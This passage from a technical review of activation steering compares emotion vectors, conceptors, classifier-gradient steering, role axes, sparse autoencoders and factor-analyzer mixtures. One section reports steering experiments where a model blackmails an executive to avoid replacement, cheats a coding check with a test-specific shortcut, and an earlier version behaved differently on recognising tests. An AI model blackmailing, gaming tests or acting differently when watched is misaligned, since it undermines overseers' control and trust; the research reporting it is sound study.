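The main direction of variation among the 171 vectors runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and explains 26% of the variance. The next roughly tracks intensity and explains 15%. For the 45 emotions that a psychological study also covered, the two directions correlate with human ratings of pleasantness and intensity at 0.81 and 0.66, respectively. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising and expect a simple model of word meanings to show much the same structure. The two directions together leave 59% of the variance unexplained,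 so a two-dimensional map of the emotions would lose much of what distinguishes them.

### What the emotion vectors change

In one experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, then converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector at the words describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. If two activities started with equal scores, Claude would choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% of the time with "hostile".

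The vectors also affected misconduct. In one test, an AI assistant reads in company emails that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. This test used an earlier version of the model because the final version recognised such scenarios as tests so readily that it blackmailed no one. In another, the model had to write a function that sums a list, but one of the checks on its code required an impossible speed. The model could cheat with a shortcut that worked only on lists like those in the checks. The table gives the results at a strength of 0.05, or 5% of the typical length of an activation.

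| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards desperate | 72% | 100% |
| Away from desperate | 0% | 0% |
| Towards calm | 0% | 0% |
| Away from calm | 66% | 100% |

Pleasantness alone can't account for such effects, since steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. Subtracting a vector also doesn't determine which emotion replaces it. Steering away from "calm" made the model panic. Steering away from "nervous" also made it blackmail more often, but confidently and with few moral reservations. Unexpectedly, blackmail peaked under weak steering towards "angry" and declined as the steering grew stronger, because a very angry model told the whole company about the affair and so gave up its leverage.

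When steering toward "desperate" made the model cheat, its text showed no clear sign of desperation. A judge that rates how well a reply expresses the target concept, as in AxBench, could therefore miss a large change in behaviour. But blackmail and cheating rates are a poor test of fine-grained control, because they don't show whether steering produced desperation or, for instance, fear.

Several emotion vectors can be active at once. Before Claude replied to a user whose dog had died, both "sad" and "loving" were elevated, and "loving" was elevated in all 12 emotional situations tested. The model also uses nearly perpendicular directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. Categories that exclude each other for one speaker can therefore still occur together when they belong to different speakers.

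Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and don't claim that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) accepts only part of this description, though it disputes the word "emotion" more than the steering results. It argues that each human emotion has variable neural signatures rather than one consistent pattern, and that Claude's vectors change its output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals.

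### One matrix for a whole concept

With a vector per emotion, the list grows with the number of emotions. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, instead use one matrix per concept, which multiplies the activation rather than adding to it. To build it, they take N activations xᵢ from sentences that express the concept and compute

R = (1/N) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ  and  C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

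R is the correlation matrix. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue σⱼ is the mean squared projection of the activations onto direction j. I is the identity matrix, and C is the conceptor. Along direction j, C multiplies the activation by

γⱼ = σⱼ / (σⱼ + a⁻²)

which is always between 0 and 1. Directions in which the concept's activations are large pass almost unchanged, and the others shrink. The number a, called the aperture, determines how much gets through.

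In an invented example, two positive reviews have activations (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), and two negative reviews have (−3, 0.5) and (−3, −0.5). The mean squares of the two components are 9 and 0.25, and the cross terms cancel. With a = 1, the multipliers are 9/10 = 0.9 and 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. Raising a to 10 makes them 0.999 and 0.96, so both components pass almost unchanged, while lowering a to 0.1 makes them 0.08 and 0.002, which removes nearly all of both.

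To steer, one can replace the activation x with either βCx or the mixture (1 − β)x + βCx, where β is the strength. With a = 1 and β = 0.5, the mixture turns the positive review (3, 0.5) into (2.85, 0.3) and the negative review (−3, 0.5) into (−2.85, 0.3). Sentiment now makes up more of each activation, but the sign of the sentiment is unchanged. This is true for any a, because βCx multiplies the first coordinate by a positive number at any positive β, and so does the mixture as long as β is at most 1, as it was in the experiments.

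Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues deliberately build each conceptor from both poles, so that it represents sentiment in general. They infer that a conceptor can achieve anything that adding a vector can, because the main directions of the pooled activations contain at least 95% of the difference in means for sentiment in their Gemma models. This doesn't follow, because a subspace can contain the direction from negative to positive even if the matrix never moves an activation from one side to the other. An activation at (0, 1), neutral in this example, also stays neutral.

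Their results measure the share of prompts on which a classifier scores the steered reply higher than the unsteered one on the target. In Gemma 2 2B, the conceptor scored 0.76 on positive prompts and 0.48 on negative ones. An ordinary difference-in-means vector scored 0.64 and 0.16, and its reverse scored 0.21 and 0.72. A vector can steer replies toward one pole at the expense of the other, while the conceptor mostly strengthens what is already there. When asked whether people should value sentiment or logic more, the unsteered model argued for logic and the steered one for sentiment.

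For a concept with many values, such as emotion, a conceptor built from all of them would presumably make text more emotional without steering it toward grief or joy in particular. Steering toward grief would require a conceptor built only from sad stories, so each emotion would need its own conceptor matrix.

### Combining conceptors and testing them

Conceptors have counterparts of the logical operations:

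- NOT A = I − A
- A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹
- A OR B = NOT((NOT A) AND (NOT B))

If A and B share the same eigenvectors, each operation works on one pair of multipliers at a time. For multipliers p and q, AND gives pq/(p + q − pq). Suppose that A is the sentiment conceptor from the example and B a second one with multipliers 0.9 and 0.8:

| Conceptor | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
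| A | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| NOT A | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| A AND B | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| A OR B | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| B AND NOT A | 0.10 | 0.67 |

AND keeps a direction only if both conceptors do, so it needs concepts that overlap. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions whose four options matched both concepts, only the first, only the second, or neither. For abortion and LGBTQ rights, which overlap a good deal, AND raised the probability of the option matching both from 0.29 to 0.34. Keeping abortion and excluding LGBTQ rights raised the probability of the abortion-only option from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the LGBTQ-only option from 0.31 to 0.22. These changes were as intended, but they were modest and came from the best settings found.

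On 500 open-ended prompts per concept, conceptors beat the additive methods throughout:

| Model and concept | Conceptor | Adding the concept's mean | Adding the mean minus a neutral mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 2B, political leaning | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 2B, depression | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, sentiment | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
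| Gemma 2 9B, political leaning | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 9B, depression | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The advantage is clear for sentiment but small for most of the other concepts. Both additive methods differ from the usual one because they average over the two poles, so they can't steer toward a particular pole. The comparison is therefore fair for strengthening a concept but provides no evidence about choosing a value.

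Conceptors also damaged the text less often than the additive methods when used with the mixture formula. With this formula, 13% of settings produced replies averaging more than twice the normal length, usually a sign of repetition, compared with 30% and 58% for the additive methods. The replacement formula steered more strongly, but 38% of its settings produced replies this long.

### Steering by the gradient of a classifier

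Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, developed K-Steering to push towards several values at once. They train a small neural network to read an activation and give each of K labels a logit. To steer, they choose a set of target labels T⁺ and a set of labels to avoid, T⁻, and define the loss

L(x) = −(mean logit of the labels in T⁺) + (mean logit of the labels in T⁻)

If one set is empty, its term drops out. The loss is low when the targets score high and the avoided labels score low. One update moves the activation a step of size α against the gradient:

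x′ = x − α∇L(x)

The classifier has two hidden layers, so its gradient can differ from one activation to another. In an invented example with two coordinates, the logit for "concise", the target, is x₁x₂ and the logit for "casual", which we want to avoid, is −x₂. The loss is then −x₁x₂ − x₂, and its gradient is (−x₂, −x₁ − 1). The table shows one update with α = 0.5 from two starting points, and what happens when we reuse the update computed at (1, 2) elsewhere.

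| Start | Push | End | Concise logit | Casual logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 3) | 2 → 6 | −2 → −3 |
| (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−2, −2) | 2 → 4 | 2 → 2 |
| (−1, −2) | (1, 1), reused | (0, −1) | 2 → 0 | 2 → 1 |

A fixed steering vector would reuse the same push everywhere, and from (−1, −2) it would make the reply less concise.

Oozeer and colleagues wrote two sets of questions, one that could be answered in any of six tones (such as cautious, empathetic or expert) and one that could be answered in any of ten debating styles (such as analogy or straw man). They compared K-Steering with averaged difference-in-means vectors. For every combination of labels, they searched for the largest steering strength at which a judge model still rated the text as coherent. They then ran a separate classifier on the activations in the last layer. The table gives the rise in the classifier's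 average probability for the target tones.

| Number of target tones | Largest possible rise | Averaged vectors: OLMo, Llama, Mistral | K-Steering: OLMo, Llama, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.11, 0.12, 0.24 | 0.37, 0.17, 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.13, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.21, 0.17, 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.04, 0.00, 0.03 | 0.09, 0.07, 0.07 |

The column of largest possible rises follows from the classifier's design and isn't in the paper. Oozeer and colleagues call the classifier multi-label, but its softmax makes the six probabilities add up to 1, as if the tones excluded each other. A reply that is perfectly concise, cautious and empathetic can therefore score at most a third for each, and the average without steering is already a sixth. So the lower figures for two and three tones aren't evidence that the tones interfere with each other. The steering is less affected because it uses the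 logits, which can rise together. A classifier with a separate yes-or-no output for each tone would suit the task better.

K-Steering beats the averaged vectors in every case but one, although the paper's text reports that it wins them all. The exception is steering Mistral toward two tones. The evidence from actual replies is weaker. For each model, dataset and number of labels, Oozeer and colleagues took the combination of labels for which the classifier measured the largest gap between the methods, and had a language model judge the replies. The judge preferred K-Steering in 10 of 15 cases, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about 15% of the time. With three target labels, the hardest setting, it preferred K-Steering in only two of five.

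K-Steering's advantage over difference-in-means vectors also disappeared when both methods steered at all layers to replace one debating style with another. Across six pairs of styles, the best scores averaged 0.75 for K-Steering and 0.78 for difference-in-means vectors. So a non-linear classifier seems to help when steering is limited to one layer, but the results don't show that it is necessary for combining tones.

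### Directions that depend on the context

In *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, Li, Li and Huang (2026) also steer along a gradient, but they train a separate score f for each binary concept. The score is positive on one side of a learned boundary and negative on the other, and the steering direction at an activation x is ∇f(x). They use the same score at many layers, after a learned projection maps the layers' activations into a common space, and they recompute the direction as the text grows.

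On multiple-choice questions about seven personality traits, the method led Llama 2 7B to choose the desired answer 87.2% of the time on average, compared with 74.2% for the best competing method and 64.3% for difference-in-means vectors added at several layers. For narcissism, the rate was 90.2%, while those vectors did about as well as guessing. In free text, the method was only slightly ahead, with an average score of 2.86 out of 5 compared with 2.82 for a vector trained on preferred answers.

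To combine concepts, Li and colleagues want every score to be positive, which means raising the lowest one. They use a smooth version of the minimum:

g(x) = −τ log(e^(−f₁(x)/τ) + e^(−f₂(x)/τ))

Its gradient is a weighted average of the two concepts' gradients. If f₁ = 3, f₂ = 1 and τ = 1, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so the concept with the lower value gets most of the weight. K-Steering's loss weights all target logits equally, even when one is already high.

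In practice, this raised average accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.6 points over the best competing method on three combinations of two or three traits. The traits also still interfered with each other. Steering towards an interest in science reached 96.2% alone but 74.2% when combined with a desire for wealth. The formula also assumes that some activation satisfies both concepts. If the values exclude each other, no such activation exists, and raising the lower score leads towards the border between them, where the output may show neither value.

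### Ordering roles from individuals to institutions

Roles are another concept with many values, but one can also steer a property that all roles have. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) study social scale in five levels, with a worried parent at level 1, a hospital administrator at level 3 and a World Bank president at level 5. They asked each model to answer 240 questions in 75 roles, with five wordings of the instruction, and averaged the activations for each role. The axis is the mean of these averages for roles at levels 4 and 5 minus the mean for roles at levels 1 and 2.

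In Qwen3 8B, this axis has a cosine of 0.97 with the main direction of variation among the roles, and that direction explains 53% of the variance. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine is similar but the main direction explains only 31%, so larger models may distinguish roles in more ways. Average positions in Qwen for levels 1 to 5 are 0.5, 11.1, 17.3, 22.6 and 23.3.

The order is partly built in, since four of the five levels define the axis. When Qin and colleagues shuffled the labels and rebuilt the axis each time, neither the agreement between role and level nor the gap between levels 4 and 5 was significantly greater than expected by chance. The alignment with the main direction of variation was significant in their permutation tests. The order also appeared in subject areas that weren't used to build the axis.

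The researchers steered the model by adding α times the axis at every generated token, and a judge model rated the social scale of the replies from 1 to 5. One set of 40 prompts was about social policy, and another set of 12 invited local, personal answers.

| Model and prompts | α = −4 | No steering | α = +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, policy | 4.82 | 4.90 | 4.98 |
| Qwen3 8B, personal | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.67 |
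| Llama 3.1 8B, policy | 3.13 | 4.53 | 4.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, personal | 1.58 | 2.00 | 3.17 |

All the shifts go in the expected direction, but their size depends on the model and its score before steering. Qwen's policy answers already scored near the top of the scale, and its rise on personal prompts came from only five of the 12. Llama's scores shifted more, but 42.5% of its policy answers at α = −4 were repetitive or incoherent. In a small trial with α = +12 on five personal prompts, Qwen's score rose from 2.6 to 4.0 and its text stayed intact, while every Llama reply broke down.

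These strengths are large. By the formula, α = 1 moves an activation by the average gap between the small-scale and large-scale roles, about 17 units in Qwen. At α = 4, it moves by about 68, far beyond the highest level's value of 23. The experiment therefore tests whether strong steering changes the scale of an answer, not whether steering can place the model at a chosen level.

Even a well-calibrated axis would not select a role. A central bank governor and a World Bank president belong to levels with almost the same average position, so the differences between them must lie mostly in other directions. After Qin and colleagues removed the axis from the role activations, the largest remaining direction accounted for 12% to 13% of the original variance in the two 8-billion-parameter models.

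## Finding categories without labels

Most methods so far began with a hand-made list, such as 171 emotions, 75 roles or seven weekdays. This limits steering to values that someone thought of, and the list may divide a concept differently from how the model does, as the labels "black" and "white" did in the Othello model. An algorithm can instead divide a large collection of ordinary activations into parts, and researchers can then read the texts that produced the activations in each part to see what it represents. Sparse autoencoders find directions in activation space, and mixtures of factor analyzers find regions.

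### How a sparse autoencoder divides a category

Training rewards a sparse autoencoder for reconstructing activations accurately and penalises it for using many features or using them strongly, but does not require it to learn one feature per category.

Return to the example in which the vector for animal was (2, 0, 0) and the one for bird was (2, 0, 2), and suppose that a text about penguins has an activation at the bird vector. Two dictionaries can both rebuild it exactly:

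| Dictionary | Features active on the penguin text | Number active | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general animal feature (1, 0, 0) and a feature for what sets birds apart (0, 0, 1) | Both, at strength 2 each | 2 | 4 |
| A general animal feature (1, 0, 0) and a complete bird feature (0.71, 0, 0.71) | Only the bird feature, at strength 2.83 | 1 | 2.83 |

Training favours the second dictionary, in which the animal feature does not activate on penguins because the bird feature already includes the animal component. Researchers call it feature absorption when a general feature fails to activate on some of its cases because a narrower feature covers them. Someone who reads the texts that activate the animal feature would find mammals and fish, and might not notice that birds are missing. Setting the animal feature to zero would also have no effect on the penguin text, because the feature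 is already zero there.

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary has several narrow features in place of a smaller dictionary's single general one. A "bird" feature might split into separate features for songbirds, birds of prey and penguins. A category in a sparse autoencoder can therefore be one feature that misses some of its members, several features that together cover it, or a mixture of the two, as with refusal, where some features are shared across kinds of refusal and others are specific to one kind.

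### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how autoencoders divide concepts whose values have an order or vary continuously, such as weekdays, years, colours and temperatures. They distinguish three outcomes, which would look like this for weekdays:

| Outcome | How the features respond | Which features are active together |
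|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same few features respond to every day, at different strengths | All of them |
| Shattering | Each feature responds to one day or a short stretch of days | Hardly any |
| Dilution | Many features respond to overlapping sets of days | Some pairs, while other pairs exclude each other |

Capture would be the most convenient for steering, because the strengths of a few features would give the position on the circle.

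In a first experiment, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial activations by adding together points from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. They then trained autoencoders with different limits on the number of active features. Capture was best at a limit of about four. Lower limits led to shattering and higher ones to dilution, so the outcome depends on this limit as well as on the concept.

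Bhalla and colleagues next trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the best small group of features failed to reconstruct a concept's shape, and adding features kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupies. They classify this as dilution. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders learned some features that respond to a particular final digit, and so activate every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. A year such as 1987 would then combine a "7" feature and a "1980s" feature.

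Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains why steering with a single feature is often weak or brittle, since the push moves the activation off the curve instead of along it. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. In their steering experiments, they moved activations between labelled centroids, such as those for Wednesday and Thursday, and didn't use autoencoder features.

### Putting the features back together

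Steering with a whole category requires finding the features that belong to it. Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary vectors by cosine similarity, which was enough to find the weekday circle. Bhalla and colleagues point out that this method can fail, because features that jointly span a shape may be nearly at right angles to each other, and features for different parts of a shape need not point in similar directions.

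They group features by when they are active instead. Let sᵢ be 1 when feature i is active and −1 when it isn't. They fit the model

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum covers all pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active in general. Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j are active together more often than the rest of the model would predict, and negative if they avoid each other. Physicists know this as the Ising model. A large Jᵢⱼ of either sign counts as a link, so features for Monday and Tuesday can end up in one group even if they are never active on the same token.

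In a test with three features each for colours, weekdays and temperatures, these links clearly separated the three concepts. A simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, also did so, but cosine similarity did not. The test covered only nine features, which the researchers had selected with labelled data. When they applied the method to a whole autoencoder without labels, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

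Bhalla and colleagues describe this grouping as a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups. They didn't test it on a hierarchy such as animals, where absorption could also be a problem, and they didn't steer with the groups it found.

### Crowded features are easier to steer

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that an autoencoder's geometry gives some indication of how strongly one must push a feature. They added each of several refusal-related features at strengths from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points. They then compared this strength with the feature's neighbour density, which is its average cosine similarity to the 50 closest vectors in the dictionary.

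Features in crowded neighbourhoods needed less strength. At layer 20, the rank correlation between density and required strength was −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B and −0.29 in Gemma 2 2B. The relationship disappeared in the deepest layer tested in Gemma 2 2B and was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, at about −0.2. In Qwen3 8B, geometry predicted whether a feature could reach the threshold, but not how much strength it needed. Density is therefore useful for choosing which features to try first, but finding the right strength still requires a search.

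The proposed explanation is that steering with one feature also moves the activation along neighbouring features. If two dictionary vectors have a cosine similarity of c, adding α times the first moves the activation by αc along the second. With c = 0.6 and α = 5, it moves by 3. This helps if the neighbours also promote refusal and the goal is any kind of refusal. But for animals, a penguin feature surrounded by other bird features might be easy to steer with but imprecise, because the same push would also favour ostriches and puffins.

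Khan and colleagues left such side effects for later work. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, measured them, but for directions built from labelled pairs of antonyms. They made 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, and steered a model's representation of one word at a time while asking the model to describe that word. Steering along one axis also changed the answers on others, and the cosine similarity between the two axes strongly predicted the size and direction of the change. For example, steering "piano" towards beautiful would also make the model more likely to call it soft.

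### A mixture of factor analyzers

The mixture of factor analyzers, which Shafran and colleagues apply to language models, represents an activation by its region and its position within that region. The model assumes that each activation arises in two steps. First, chance selects a region k with probability πₖ. Then the activation is

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

The parts are:

- πₖ, the mixture weight, is the share of activations that come from region k.
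- μₖ, the centroid, is the region's centre.
- Wₖ, the loading matrix, has a few columns, which span the main directions in which activations vary within the region.
- z contains the local coordinates, one for each column, drawn from a standard normal distribution.
- ε is noise, independent for each number in the activation, with variances in a diagonal matrix Ψ that all regions share.

The activations in region k thus form a Gaussian cloud with covariance Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ. Training uses no labels. It adjusts the weights, centroids, loadings and noise to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

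To assign an activation to regions, one compares how well each region explains it:

Rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

N is the Gaussian density, and Rₖ(x) is called the responsibility of region k. The responsibilities always add up to 1. Within a region, the best estimate of the local coordinates is

ẑ = (I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹WᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ)

### Two regions by hand

Suppose there are two regions in three dimensions, with equal weights and a noise variance of 1 in each coordinate:

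| Region | Centroid | Loading | Variance in each coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | (6, 2, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | 1, 10, 1 |
| Vehicles | (3, 8, 0) | (0, 0, 3) | 1, 1, 10 |

Animals vary along the second coordinate, say from fish at the low end to birds at the high end, and vehicles vary along the third.

An activation at (6, 8, 0) is at distance 6 from the animal centroid and 3 from the vehicle centroid, so picking the nearest centroid would classify it as a vehicle. The mixture divides each squared difference by the variance in that coordinate, which gives 36/10 = 3.6 for animals and 9/1 = 9 for vehicles. The two clouds have equal volume, so the odds in favour of animals are e^((9 − 3.6)/2), or about 15 to 1, and the responsibility of the animal region is 94%. The local coordinate is ẑ = 3 × 6 / (1 + 9) = 1.8, near the bird end. The centroid plus the local part gives (6, 7.4, 0), which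 leaves 0.6 as noise.

We now steer a vehicle activation at (3, 8, 3). As before, the first intervention moves it a fraction α of the way to the animal centroid. The second changes its local coordinates by v, so x′ = x + Wv.

| Intervention | Result | Responsibility of the animal region |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 8, 3) | Below 1% |
| Towards the animal centroid, α = 0.25 | (3.75, 6.5, 2.25) | 1% |
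| Towards the animal centroid, α = 0.5 | (4.5, 5, 1.5) | 95% |
| Towards the animal centroid, α = 0.8 | (5.4, 3.2, 0.6) | Above 99% |
| The same, then v = 1, towards birds | (5.4, 6.2, 0.6) | 96% |
| The same, then v = −1, towards fish | (5.4, 0.2, 0.6) | Above 99% |

Moving towards the centroid enters the category, and changing the local coordinate then selects among its members. The order matters because a local step that selects a subcategory from one starting point can leave the category from another. After a move of only α = 0.5, for example, the step towards birds would lead to (4.5, 8, 1.5), where the responsibility of the animal region is 6%.

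When a region has more than one loading, the individual columns have no fixed meaning, because rotating them among themselves leaves the covariance unchanged. The training data therefore determine the local subspace but not its axes.

### What the regions contain

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations and gave each region ten loadings. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National", while others covered a broad theme, such as film genres.

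Some broad regions look much like a category with subcategories. In Gemma, moving towards the centroid of one region promoted words such as "continent", "Europe" and "France". One loading promoted words about Africa, and another promoted words about Southeast Asia.

A category can also extend over several regions. Emotions, for example, had separate regions for happiness and surprise. Shafran and colleagues used a language model to compare each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours. For 61% of the regions, at least one neighbour had the same theme, and for 20% all three did. Neighbouring regions are therefore a reasonable place to look for the rest of a category, but the mixture doesn't show where the category ends.

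The mixture also has to assign every activation to the region that explains it best, even when the activation is unlike anything in the training data and no region explains it well. Shafran and colleagues state that autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately in all settings, but by their own figures, the mixture with 32,000 regions had the lower error in two of the four layers.

*Through the LENS* (2026) extends the method to models that process images as well as text.

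### Locating an attribute

One test of a decomposition is whether it isolates the part of an activation that the model uses for a particular attribute. Shafran and colleagues tested this on the RAVEL benchmark, where the attribute is the continent, country or language associated with an entity, and on a multiple-choice benchmark, where it is the position of the correct answer. A method does well if altering the part it isolated changes the model's answer as intended.

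| Model and attribute | PCA | Autoencoder | Mixture | Masking | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
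| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

Masking and DAS are supervised. Masking selects individual coordinates of the activation, while DAS learns a subspace. The mixture beats the autoencoder in all eight rows and masking in five, and comes close to DAS on most of the RAVEL attributes.

However, these results depend on labels. Shafran and colleagues trained new, much smaller mixtures on the benchmark's examples, then used its labels to learn which centroids and loadings to keep for each attribute.

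A single factor analyzer, with one centroid and one set of loadings, matched the mixture on RAVEL, so the results also don't show that entity attributes need many regions. The centroids of the Gemma mixture matched it on their own too, with scores of 86, 64 and 59. Continents and countries thus appear to be recoverable either from the region or from one shared low-rank subspace. For the position of the answer, however, the single analyzer scored only about 35 in both models, and the Gemma centroids alone scored 39.

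### Steering towards a region

To test steering, Shafran and colleagues sampled 250 centroids or autoencoder features per layer and had the models continue "I think that". They scored the continuations as in AxBench, but only for the concept and fluency, and kept the best steering strength for each centroid or feature.

In Gemma, the median score for centroids was about twice that for autoencoder features, and in Llama it was about a third higher, except at the earlier layer. Centroids also beat difference-in-means vectors in most settings. Their advantage came from stronger expression of the concept, since their fluency was mostly a little lower. Prompting and ReFT-r1, which trains a vector on labelled examples, did better than all of these methods.

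The methods steered towards different targets, which weakens the comparison. Each centroid was judged on the theme of its own region, and each feature on its own published description. ReFT-r1 used a third set of concepts. If regions usually have broader or better-described themes, centroids would score higher for that reason alone. MAXBENCH avoids this by giving every method the same concepts. A smaller check in Gemma's later layer also suggests a narrower gap, with mean scores of 0.24 for 100 centroids and 0.195 for 100 features.

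The same check supports treating a centroid as a location. When the researchers added the centroid to the activation instead of moving the activation towards it, the score fell from 0.24 to 0.124.

Shafran and colleagues report no scores for the second intervention, changing the local coordinates, and only list the words it promotes. In a region for superheroes in Llama, one loading promoted words about Superman and another promoted words about Batman. Choosing an instance within a category requires this kind of control, so the lack of a measured result is a large gap.

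### Starting from labelled examples

Gaussian Concept Subspace, a method from 2025, also fits a Gaussian, but to directions instead of activations. It trains many linear probes for one concept, each on a different sample of labelled examples, and fits the Gaussian to the probes' weight vectors. Vectors drawn from this distribution can be used as steering vectors.

The spread within a factor-analyzer region for birds reflects how activations about penguins differ from those about ostriches, while the spread among probes for "bird" reflects how the estimated direction changes with the training sample. Ten vectors drawn from the probe distribution therefore push towards birds in general in similar ways, and there is no particular reason to expect each to produce a different bird.

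Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, start from labelled examples too, but look for divisions among them. They enclose a concept's activations in a "capsule", which limits both the angle from a central axis and the length of the activation:

1 − cos(x, a) ≤ s  and  n_low ≤ ‖x‖ ≤ n_high

The axis a is the average direction of the examples. The limits s, n_low and n_high are just wide enough to include all of them.

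Capsules fitted to 50 examples contained about 94% of new examples of the same concept, but many also contained a lot of unrelated examples. For 43 categories of word meaning in Qwen2.5 1.5B, only 57% of the examples inside a capsule belonged to its category when members and non-members were equally common, which implies that roughly 72% of non-members were inside too. Appapogu and colleagues would call such a region nearly complete but far from exclusive. For capsules fitted to occurrences of particular words, 79% of the examples inside were members.

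Tang and colleagues steer between meanings of one word by collecting its occurrences and clustering their directions with k-means. They subtract one cluster's centroid from another's, scale the difference to length 1 and add it to the activation. The clusters separated "church" into an institution and a building, and "plant" into a factory and an organism. In the examples they print, the steered text shifts to the chosen meaning. The researchers did not have to list the meanings beforehand, so the method can find categories within a concept specified only by a word.

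The evidence is thin, however. Tang and colleagues present a few generations from a small model, without scores or failure rates. K-means supplies the steering direction, and the capsule only sets the strength. That strength was 60% to 90% of a typical activation's length, compared with 5% in the blackmail experiments with emotion vectors.

### Where labels are still necessary

| Method | What it finds without labels | What still needs labels or human judgement |
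|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Directions | Naming the features and deciding which of them form a category |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | Regions and the directions of variation within them | Naming the regions, grouping those of one category and interpreting local directions |
| Gaussian Concept Subspace | Nothing about the concept itself | Examples with and without the concept, for every probe |
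| Capsule Lens | Clusters within a concept | Examples of the concept and names for the clusters |

Some parts are easier to name than others. Shafran and colleagues had three people classify 29 regions as broad or narrow, and all three agreed every time. People agreed much less about whether the variation along a loading concerned meaning or form, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So the local directions that might separate one bird from another are also the parts people find hardest to interpret.

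Checking coverage requires labels as well. Someone could search the descriptions of 32,000 regions for animals and steer towards each match in turn. But they would need a separate list of animals to check whether the results missed any.

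## Ten methods compared on six concepts

The MAXBENCH benchmark lists instances of six categorical concepts, and Appapogu and colleagues used these lists to compare ten methods of representing a concept in four language models. They drew random points from each representation, steered the model towards those points, and recorded which animals, countries or days appeared in the text. The test works equally well whether the representation is a line, plane, cloud or curve, because it only requires points.

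In the full benchmark, the offset of an affine subspace accounts for much of the difference between the methods. An earlier version of the work, *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces*, which appeared at an ICML workshop in 2026, described the offset as optional.

### The concepts and their examples

Four of the concepts have subcategories. The animal list has 30 instances, five each of mammals, reptiles, birds, amphibians, fish and insects. The 30 countries are divided into six world regions, the 21 vehicles into four groups and the 24 plants into five groups. The other two concepts are the days of the week and a set of well-known years, such as 1492 and 1945.

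For each instance, GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences ending in the instance's name. One describes the big cat known as the king of the beasts and ends in "lion". Appapogu and colleagues removed the last word and recorded the activation just before it, so the data represent a model about to produce the word "lion" rather than one that has just read it. The smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, ranked the intended animal first for only 47% of the sentences, compared with 82% for Gemma-3-27B. Many of the small model's activations labelled "lion" therefore come from sentences where it ranked another word first.

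No real dataset contains every animal, so the researchers fitted each method to ten incomplete versions of the data. For the four concepts with subcategories, five versions omit a whole subcategory, such as birds, and five omit individual instances from across the subcategories. For days and years, the versions omit some values at random.

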